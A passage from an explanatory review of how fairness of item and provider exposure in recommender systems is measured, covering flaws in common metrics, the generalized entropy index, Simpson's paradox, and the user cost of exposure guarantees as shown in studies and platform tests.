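Some measures, such as those based on the maximin share, fail more badly. In the 50,000-item service, that share is zero, so every item counts as having received it, including the 40,000 that nobody saw, and the score is perfect whatever the lists contain.

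Entropy can't be calculated when an item is never shown, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the researchers' tests, every model left out some items on every dataset, so the original formula never produced a number. Their version skips unseen items, which is equivalent to the usual convention of treating 0 × log 0 as 0.

Another measure follows Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar items should get similar treatment, but it compares only items the service has recommended. System A gets a perfect score because the ten items it recommends were each shown 1,000 times and the measure excludes the other 90.

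Another measure adds up the squared differences between the exposure each item gets from each user and the exposure it would get under random ranking. In a single round, every user has one item in first place, one in second place and so on, so the total is the same whichever items fill those places. On Last.fm listening data, all seven recommenders in the study scored 0.000970, including one that simply recommended the most popular artists.

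### How far the measures agree

Most of the exposure measures ranked the recommenders from most to least fair in similar orders. On Last.fm, excluding the constant measure and the one based on similar items, the lowest rank correlation between any two measures was 0.71, where 1 means identical order. With seven recommenders, this means the two measures ordered three of the 21 possible pairs differently.

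The scores differed widely between measures. One model on Last.fm scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.23 on the maximin measure, 0.68 on coverage and 0.76 on entropy, so a company could truthfully publish whichever score it liked.

Rampisela and colleagues used an artificial test to show where such gaps come from. They gave 1,000 users the same ten items from a catalog of 10,000, then gradually replaced these with items that no other user had. Near the end, one item was still in every list, while nearly all the other places held an item that appeared only once. Coverage and entropy were about 0.9, but Jain's index was only about 0.01. The Gini coefficient for that arrangement works out at 0.19. A single very popular item can therefore bring Jain's index close to its minimum, even when 90% of the catalog appears.

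They advise using the original measures only to compare systems, and the corrected ones to judge how close a system is to the best or worst possible result. They warn against using the maximin measure when there are fewer places than items, and discourage using the two measures described above that give System A a perfect score or never change. They also advise against declaring a system fair or unfair from a score alone.

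Measures that combine exposure with relevance are less reliable. In *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, Rampisela and colleagues tested them on four datasets with four recommenders. Most correlated weakly with each other, and some gave contradictory results. Their scores also tended to bunch near the bottom of the range, which makes real differences hard to see.

Two versions of the same measure can contradict each other. Both measure differences between items, but one divides each item's exposure by its relevance and the other multiplies the two. If one song has a relevance of 0.8 and another 0.4, their scores are equal under division when the first song gets twice as much exposure as the second, but under multiplication when it gets half as much. Under multiplication, a list with no relevant items also counts as perfectly fair, because every product is zero.

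The researchers recommend caution with all such measures. Rampisela's thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, includes an alternative that scores fairness and relevance separately. This alternative then measures how far a system is from the Pareto frontier, the set of combinations of scores where neither can improve without the other getting worse.

### An index with adjustable emphasis

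Even a well-behaved score involves a choice about which inequalities matter most. Two more versions of the 100-item service both have a Gini coefficient of 0.09. System D leaves nine providers unseen and shows each of the other 91 about 110 times, while System E shows one provider to all 1,000 users and each of the other 99 about 91 times. Someone worried about excluded providers would prefer System E, while someone worried about dominant ones would prefer System D.

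The generalized entropy index, which economists developed to study incomes, has a setting for this choice. For M providers with exposures e, it is:

index(α) = (sum over providers of [(e / mean exposure)^α − 1]) / (M × α × (α − 1))

The formula doesn't work when α is 0 or 1, so the index uses the values it approaches there:

- for α = 1, the average of (e / mean) × ln(e / mean)
- for α = 0, the average of ln(mean / e)

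The index is 0 when all providers have equal exposure and rises with inequality. A low α gives more weight to providers far below the mean, and a high α to those far above it.

| | System D (nine unseen) | System E (one dominant) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Index, α = 0 | Infinite | 0.07 |
| Index, α = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Index, α = 1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Index, α = 2 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

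The order reverses between 0.5 and 1. Values in different rows are on different scales, so only comparisons along a row mean anything.

Two of the older measures, entropy and Jain's index, are special cases. With a fixed number of providers, the index at α = 1 ranks systems as entropy does. At α = 2 it equals ½ × (1 / Jain's index − 1), so it ranks them as Jain's index does. An auditor who picks one of these measures is therefore also choosing a value of α, perhaps without knowing it.

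The index can also be used with a merit rule. Li and colleagues point out that if the index is calculated from the ratio of each provider's exposure to the exposure it is due, it equals 0 when all providers have the same ratio.

### Inequality between and within groups

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, had already used the index to judge algorithms that make predictions about people. They argued that a measure of unfairness should meet conditions that economists set for measures of income inequality. One condition is that the score must fall when benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. Coverage fails this test because moving 100 showings from one visible item to another leaves coverage unchanged.

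They also wanted a measure that splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The Gini coefficient doesn't do this, but the generalized entropy index does:

- The between-group part is the index recalculated as if every provider had its group's average exposure.
- The within-group part is the sum over groups of (group's share of providers) × (group mean / overall mean)^α × (index inside the group).

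In System A, ten providers have ten times the mean exposure and 90 have none. At α = 2, the index is:

(10 × (10² − 1) + 90 × (0² − 1)) / (100 × 2 × 1) = 4.5

Adding the protected group of 20 does not change this total. Both groups average 100 showings, so the between-group part is zero. In each group, a tenth of the providers have ten times the mean, so the index is 4.5. All of the inequality is within groups, which the comparison of averages did not show.

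The split also shows when a remedy for inequality between groups increases inequality overall. Suppose the 20 protected providers get 50 showings each and the other 80 get 112.5 each. The index at α = 2 is 0.03, all of it between groups. The platform then takes 1,000 showings from the larger group and gives them to two protected providers, who now have 550 each. Both groups now average 100 showings per provider, so the between-group part falls to zero, but the total rises to 0.225, about seven times what it was.

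Speicher and colleagues found a milder version of this in data on criminal defendants. When they trained a model to even out one type of error between white and other defendants, inequality among the white defendants rose. Total inequality also rose over part of the range they tested. Inequality between the two groups had initially been only a small part of the total.

The split between the within-group and between-group parts depends on how the auditor draws the groups. They proved that dividing people by a second attribute as well as the first can never reduce the between-group part. In the earlier example where a service shows only rural men and urban women, the index at α = 2 is 0.5. All of that inequality is within groups if the auditor groups people by gender alone or by location alone, but it is all between groups if the auditor uses both. If every provider is its own group, all inequality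 is between groups.

### Eight fairness methods compared

Li and colleagues applied the index to provider exposure in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*. They used three datasets: computer games and their publishers on Steam, video games and their brands on Amazon, and beers and their breweries on the site BeerAdvocate. They combined each of two base recommenders, LightGCN and SASRec, with eight fairness methods. SASRec predicts a user's next choice from the sequence of past ones. Four of the fairness methods change the training, and the other four, including FairRec and P-MMF, re-rank the finished lists.

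A method can always look fairer by giving up more accuracy. To limit this, the researchers tuned each method so that its ranking quality on validation data was as close as possible to 90% of the base recommender's. They calculated the index for lists of 20 items at α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and averaged the results over five runs.

Some methods led at every setting, such as P-MMF, which had the lowest index throughout on the Amazon data with LightGCN. Elsewhere the ranking changed with α. On BeerAdvocate with SASRec, FairRec was best at α = 0 and 0.5, while another re-ranking method, ElasticRank, was best at 1 and 2. FairRec did better on the Gini coefficient and ElasticRank did better on entropy, so two auditors using these standard measures would have recommended different methods.

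The most striking case is FOCF, one of the training methods, on the Amazon data with LightGCN:

| | LightGCN alone | With FOCF |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Index, α = 0 | 9.47 | 13.22 |
| Index, α = 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.13 |
| Index, α = 1 | 2.43 | 2.04 |
| Index, α = 2 | 13.09 | 6.65 |

FOCF made exposure slightly more equal as measured by the Gini coefficient. It reduced concentration among the most-shown brands, but inequality among the least-shown brands grew, which an auditor who checked only the Gini coefficient would have missed.

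The figures for α = 0 depend heavily on how many providers are never shown, though. A single unseen provider would make the index infinite, so the researchers add a trillionth of the mean exposure to every provider before calculating it. With 159 brands, each unseen brand then adds about 0.17 to the index, so about two dozen more would be enough to explain the whole rise from 9.47 to 13.22.

The size of the added amount is arbitrary, and it can change which method has the lower index. In one run on Steam with SASRec, FOCF left no publisher unseen and P-MMF left two. FOCF's index was 1.77 whether the researchers added a trillionth or a billionth of the mean, but P-MMF's was 1.96 with a trillionth and 1.63 with a billionth. They advise also reporting the number of unseen providers, which may be more useful than the index. SASRec alone left 23 of the 42 publishers unseen in that run, although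 its lists had more than 160,000 places for about 1,200 games.

Most of the reversals recurred in most runs. Of 12 pairs of methods on Steam that changed order between α = 0 and α = 2, seven did so in all five runs, four did so in four runs, and one, whose scores were close, did so in only one run.

The researchers also split the index by dividing providers into three groups by catalog size. In most settings, particularly on Steam and BeerAdvocate, the larger part of the inequality was within groups. It came mainly from providers with similar-sized catalogs getting very different exposure, rather than from providers with large catalogs getting more exposure per item than those with small ones. When the researchers grouped providers by how many interactions their items had in the training data, the between-group part was often much larger, especially on Steam. This pattern would be expected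 if the recommenders favor items that are already popular, but the split doesn't prove that this is the cause.

A serious limit is that the researchers merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one artificial provider. This combined 52 publishers on Steam (more than half), 114 brands on Amazon and 614 breweries on BeerAdvocate (almost half). If half of the merged breweries were never shown, the index would not reflect this as long as the others brought up the average. The "small-catalog" group therefore consists mostly of providers with at least ten items, and the study provides little evidence about a brewer with one beer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that merging can hide inequality among small providers and may change which method looks fairest.

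### Per-user and pooled comparisons

Another problem with group comparisons that take relevance into account is that two similar methods can give opposite answers. An auditor may want to know whether relevant songs from independent artists get as much exposure as relevant songs from a major label. The auditor can compare the two groups' exposure for each listener and average the differences, or pool all the cases in which a song is relevant to a listener and compare each group's average exposure.

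Suppose a service ranks the same ten songs separately for two listeners, one frequent and one casual. Five of the songs are relevant to each listener. The service has plenty of data on the frequent listener and ranks the relevant songs in the top five places. It has little data on the casual listener and ranks the relevant songs in the bottom five. The table gives the places of the relevant songs and their average exposure under the usual position weights.

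| | Major label | Independent artists |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent listener | Place 2: 0.63 | Places 1, 3, 4, 5: 0.58 |
| Casual listener | Places 6, 7, 8, 9: 0.33 | Place 10: 0.29 |
| Both pooled | 0.39 | 0.52 |

For each listener, the major label's songs get more exposure on average. When the two listeners are pooled, the independent songs get more on average, because most of them are relevant to the listener whose tastes the service predicts well. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In a case at the University of California, Berkeley, men had a higher overall rate of admission to graduate study, even though women did slightly better within departments. This happened because men had applied more to departments that admitted a larger share of their applicants.

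Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, identified the problem in recommenders and proved that the pooled gap is the sum of two parts:

- Z × (sum over users of [a × b / (a + b)] × the user's own gap)
- sum over users of (a/A − b/B) × (share of the catalog irrelevant to the user) × (performance for the user)

Here a and b are the numbers of independent and major-label songs relevant to the user, A and B are their totals over all users, and Z is 1/A + 1/B. Performance is the average exposure of relevant songs minus that of irrelevant ones. In the example, the first part is −0.03 and the second is +0.16, which add up to the pooled gap of +0.13 in favor of independent artists. The second part reflects how well the service ranks songs for each group's audience and how many relevant songs compete for places in those rankings.

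The pooled figure is closer to what artists experience, since an artist whose fans get poor recommendations loses exposure whatever the reason. The per-user figure isolates how the service ranks the two kinds of song for the same person. A platform that looked only at the pooled figure might promote the major label's songs, which would widen the gap in both listeners' lists.

The per-user figure is much harder to obtain because a service usually learns whether a user liked one or two items, not all the relevant ones. Prost and colleagues estimate it from experiments that move a randomly chosen item up the list and record whether the user liked it. They then reweight the results so that both groups of items have the same mix of users. In 160 simulations, the estimate was off by 0.9 percentage points on average, while the pooled gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 points.

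The researchers also tried this on a real recommender. One group of providers got less exposure than the other when all users were pooled, but more when the researchers compared similar users. They published only the direction and relative size of the gaps because the data were sensitive. The correction covers only the user characteristics they included, so other differences between the two audiences could still affect the result.

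## What exposure guarantees cost users

By the recommender's own estimates, every place that an exposure guarantee gives to a less relevant item makes some user's list worse. This is the main objection to such guarantees. Researchers measure the damage as the price of fairness, the share of user benefit lost:

price of fairness = (benefit without the rule − benefit with the rule) / (benefit without the rule)

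In the earlier example with two users and two items, guaranteeing each item at least half a unit of exposure reduced user utility by 4%, equal exposure reduced it by 8%, and max-min fairness on impact reduced it by 22%. In Wang and Joachims' film experiment, TSFD Rank reduced it by only 2%. The loss depends on both the rule and how much users' tastes differ.

### When item fairness is nearly free

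Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, use a model in which each user sees one item, drawn at random with probabilities that the platform chooses. The user and the item both gain the item's relevance to that user. To make the gains comparable, the researchers scale them:

- user's score = (expected relevance of what the user sees) / (relevance of the user's favorite item)
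- item's score = (relevance the item gains from users who see it) / (relevance it would gain if everyone saw it)

The platform then solves this problem:

maximize the lowest user score, subject to: lowest item score ≥ γ × (highest possible value of the lowest item score)

The setting γ runs from 0, where there is no fairness rule, to 1, where items are treated as fairly as possible. When γ is 0, all users see their favorite item and score 1. The price of fairness is how far the lowest user score, not the average, falls when γ goes from 0 to 1.

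Suppose there are two items, A and B, and each user rates one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The price depends on how many users prefer each:

| Users' tastes | What users see when γ = 1 | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Half prefer A, half prefer B | Everyone sees their favorite | 0% |
| 90% prefer A, 10% prefer B | Fans of A see B about a third of the time | 29% |
| Everyone prefers A | Everyone sees B half the time | 44% |

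When users have opposed tastes in two items, A and B, the lists that suit them best are also the fairest to the items. But if all users prefer A, giving B more exposure means showing it to people who would rather see A. The loss to users is greater in larger catalogs. If 100 items competed for users with identical tastes, the strictest rule would show each item 1% of the time, even if users liked only one of them.

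Greenwood and colleagues proved a general version for two types of users who rank any number of items in exactly opposite orders. Users lose least when the types are equally common, and the loss grows as either becomes dominant. The researchers also proved that if users fall into K types, there is an optimal solution in which at most K − 1 items go to more than one type. With two types and 100 items, that solution shows at least 99 items to only one type each, so the platform achieves fairness mostly by matching items to types of users rather than by showing everyone a little of everything.

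They therefore advise applying item fairness across all users together instead of separately within each sub-market. A music service that required fair exposure among jazz fans alone would have to play them metal, even though metal could get its exposure from metal fans, who would be glad to hear it.

### Users the system knows little about

Exposure guarantees can leave new users with the items that nobody else wants. Suppose half of a service's known listeners rate a jazz track at 1 and a metal track near 0, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone rates a polka track at 0.2. The service has no data on new listeners, so it predicts average ratings for them, about 0.5 for jazz and metal and 0.2 for polka.

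A fairness rule that requires some exposure for the polka track leads the service to show it to new listeners, because this appears to reduce their utility by only 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a known listener. But each new listener is actually a jazz fan or a metal fan, and gets 0.2 from the polka track instead of the 1 they would get from their preferred genre. Without the rule, the service would guess between jazz and metal and be right about half the time.

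Greenwood and colleagues proved that in a setting like this, wrong estimates reduce the worst-off user's benefit by at most half without item fairness, but can eliminate nearly all of it under the strictest item-fairness rule. Maximizing the lowest user score does not prevent this, because the estimates don't show how badly new users are doing.

PFAR instead puts the burden mainly on people with varied tastes. Farastu and colleagues, whom Greenwood and colleagues cite, point out that this gives users a reason to appear fussier than they are.

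### A test with research papers

To measure these effects in practice, Greenwood and colleagues built a trial recommender for arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. The items were 14,307 computer science papers from 2020, and the users were 20,512 authors who had also posted earlier work. The team scored a paper's relevance to an author by how similar its wording was to the closest match among that author's earlier papers. Each run used 200 papers and 500 authors.

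The worst-off author lost fairly little until the rule required about 90% of the highest possible item fairness. Beyond that, the loss rose steeply. It was also larger in groups of authors with similar interests, as the theory predicts. A platform may therefore avoid most of the loss by stopping slightly short of the strictest rule.

The researchers then hid the histories of 10% of the authors to imitate new users. The worst-off of these authors received such poor recommendations without a fairness rule that adding one made no difference on average. This is the main reason the theorem's worst case did not occur.

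Each author saw only one paper, so the results may not carry over to lists of ten. The similarity scores are also only a rough guide to what the authors would have wanted to read, since the scores weakly predicted which papers they later cited (adjusted R² of 0.09, where 1 is perfect prediction).

### Spreading the cost over users

An average loss of 5% could mean that 1,000 users each lose 5%, or that 100 of them lose half their benefit and the rest lose nothing. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found that methods for raising aggregate diversity affect users unequally. In one test on MovieLens, they replaced some of the films in users' top-five lists with others whose predicted ratings were above a threshold. Coverage rose from 1.6% to 60.5%.

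The method changed some users' lists much more than others, while the predicted loss stayed fairly even. The Gini coefficient across users rose from almost 0 to 0.20 for the number of original films they kept, but only to 0.04 for the predicted ratings of their lists relative to the originals. How unfair the changes were to users depends on how accurate the predicted ratings were.

*TFROM* is designed to give every user the same proportional loss in recommendation quality. Its offline version fills the first place in every list, then the second, and so on. Before filling each place after the first, it sorts users by the quality of their lists so far. Each user in turn gets the most relevant remaining item whose provider is still within its fair share of exposure.

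The method aims to give more of the next loss to users who have lost least so far. However, the published procedure handles the best-served users first, when more providers still have exposure available. Reversing the order would seem to fit the aim better. In tests on flights, local businesses and clothing, list quality usually fell by less than 10%.

### When neglected providers leave

These calculations treat the catalog as fixed. If providers with too little exposure stop supplying items, the lists that suit users best today may leave them with less choice later. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with six users and three providers. A provider leaves permanently after any period in which it has fewer than two users. The table shows each user's provider and benefit, with the small difference in the paper's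 example set to 0.1.

| | Favorites, first period | Favorites, later periods | All providers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| User 2 | 2 (A) | 2 (A) | 2 (A) |
| User 3 | 1.1 (A) | 1.1 (A) | 0.9 (B) |
| User 4 | 2 (B) | 2 (B) | 2 (B) |
| User 5 | 1.1 (B) | 1.1 (B) | 0.9 (C) |
| User 6 | 2 (C) | 0 (B) | 2 (C) |
| Total | 10.2 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

If all users get their favorite provider, C has only one user and leaves. User 6 then gets nothing of value. To keep C, the platform can send it User 5, and send User 3 to B to make up for the loss. This makes users 4% worse off in the first period, but from the second period on they are 20% better off than they would have been without C.

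Mladenov and colleagues maximize only users' total benefit. Their method supports a provider if its audience would lose more from its departure than other users lose by keeping it, and it guarantees nothing to a provider that few people would miss. The method can also hurt individual users. In another of their examples, with the same difference of 0.1, the best policy raises the total from 5.4 to 5.5 but gives one user 0.8 less than that user's ideal policy would. They suggest subtracting from the total a penalty for the largest individual loss.

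In simulations with both popular and niche topics, the method kept 42 providers on average, compared with 34 when users always got the best match. Average user benefit also rose, although some of the best-served users did worse. The model assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and every provider's threshold, that users never leave and that no new providers arrive.

Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems*, Ben-Porat and Torkan (2023) model a platform that learns users' tastes as it makes recommendations. The platform must find out which providers matter most to users while recommending those providers often enough that they stay.

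Huttenlocher, Li and colleagues also let users leave if their recommendations don't suit them in *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024). They proved that always showing users their favorites can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible long-run engagement. Suppose four users each prefer a different creator, and each creator needs two viewers. If all users see their favorite, every creator has one viewer and leaves. If the platform instead assigns two users to each of two creators, those two creators stay, and so do all four users as long as they find those creators acceptable.

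Exposure was perfectly equal in the version where everyone left. These models therefore support giving providers enough exposure to stay, rather than equal exposure. When places are scarce, keeping some providers can mean losing others. Huttenlocher and colleagues proved that choosing which ones to keep is NP-hard, even if the goal is only to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result.

In *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025) let the numbers of users and providers grow as well as shrink, and assumed that a provider group's content improves as the group grows. They proved that giving users the best immediate match is still optimal if all the relationships are linear and extra providers improve every group's content equally. It may not be optimal if some groups' content would improve more than others'.

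In one simulation, matching users with their current favorites did worse in the long run than choosing at random. But when users' tastes were based on data from a Chinese video app, the same approach beat random choice and did about as well as a policy that planned ahead. A mixture of the two did best. Even that test relied on assumptions about how quickly users and providers would come and go.

Guarantees can also change what providers make. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) proves that if creators compete for exposure instead of engagement, they may produce low-quality content with wide appeal, and in the worst case user benefit falls almost to zero. A limited trial period may instead raise quality. In the model of *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025), a longer guaranteed trial makes effort more worthwhile for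 new creators, even those who don't go on to wider promotion. But the trial uses up users' attention, which a cash bonus for a hit would not.

### Platform tests with reserved exposure

An ordinary A/B test can measure how much reserved exposure hurts users in the short term, but not what it adds to the catalog, because items discovered through the test group soon reach the control group too. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved this by splitting both users and videos, so that, for example, 5% of users see only 5% of the videos.

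Researchers reserved places for new and little-seen videos on a large short-video service run by Google. A video lost this help once it had enough positive responses. Over the next seven days, the number of videos that received over 100 further positive responses was 119% higher than in the control group. Over three months, the number that became major hits rose by about 50%. Reserving places had therefore uncovered videos that could succeed without continued support.

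Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, tested a similar idea on Kwai, a video app with more than 10 million creators. When someone uploads a video, the system picks 200 users who are likely to respond to it and to visit the next day, with a limit of ten such videos per user. The video then gets a bonus in those users' rankings, which makes it more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee that it will. The scheme used 2% of all exposure.

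Kwai also split both users and creators between the groups. After 21 days, the number of creators uploading each day was 2.9% higher than in the control group. Chen and colleagues report that daily users and viewing time did not fall, but give no figures. New videos in the control group already got extra exposure, so the test measured the benefit of choosing their audience better, not the benefit of reserving exposure for them.

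Better targeting can even reduce the exposure new items need. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter added to another large short-video service's system for trying out new videos. The filter skips users whose predicted satisfaction is far below the video's average. If a video satisfies 30% of viewers, give or take 5 points, the system doesn't show it to anyone whose predicted chance of being satisfied is below 20%. Trial showings fell by 20%, but the number of videos available for recommendation rose by 10%, and users were more satisfied with the new videos they saw.

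Pinterest has published longer-term evidence. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws some recommendations from a separate pool of promising new images and products. To measure the benefit, Pinterest showed one group of users only content from before the test began. The comparison group could see new content, but Pinterest removed an equal amount of content at random to keep the two groups' catalogs the same size.

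New content on Pinterest raised the number of successful shopping sessions by 18.5% in 2025. Its benefit for successful sessions overall was larger than in 2024, by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. Gudmundsson and colleagues also report that the long-term gain in user retention outweighed the short-term loss from testing new content. The number of providers above a set share of engagement rose by 99% in a year, but that comparison had no control group, so other changes at Pinterest may have contributed.

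### Why the cost is hard to measure

Most published estimates of how much users lose when lists are made fairer come from offline tests, which hide some of a user's past choices and check whether the new lists include them. Users can't have chosen items they never saw, so if a fairer list includes an obscure song that the user would have loved, the test counts it as a mistake. These tests therefore probably overstate the loss.

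Predicted relevance has a similar bias. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that ranking models tend to underestimate how much users will engage with new content and overestimate it for old content, partly because the training data depend on what the system showed before. *TFROM* measures quality by comparison with the original list, so changing the list can lower its measured quality but never raise it.

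Live tests avoid these problems, but clicks and viewing time are also imperfect measures of what is good for users. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, earlier work found that content with signs of high quality tended to have lower predicted engagement but could increase long-term retention. The review also reports that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to produce half its eventual effect on daily users. Kwai's 21-day test would therefore have shown less than half of a decline that slow.

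None of these platforms guaranteed every provider a minimum amount of exposure. Pinterest tries out only the new items that look most promising, and a video that gets Kwai's bonus can still rank below a more relevant one. The tests are good evidence that the benefits of reserving some exposure for new items can offset the losses, but they don't measure how much users would lose if platforms guaranteed exposure to the providers whose items look least promising.
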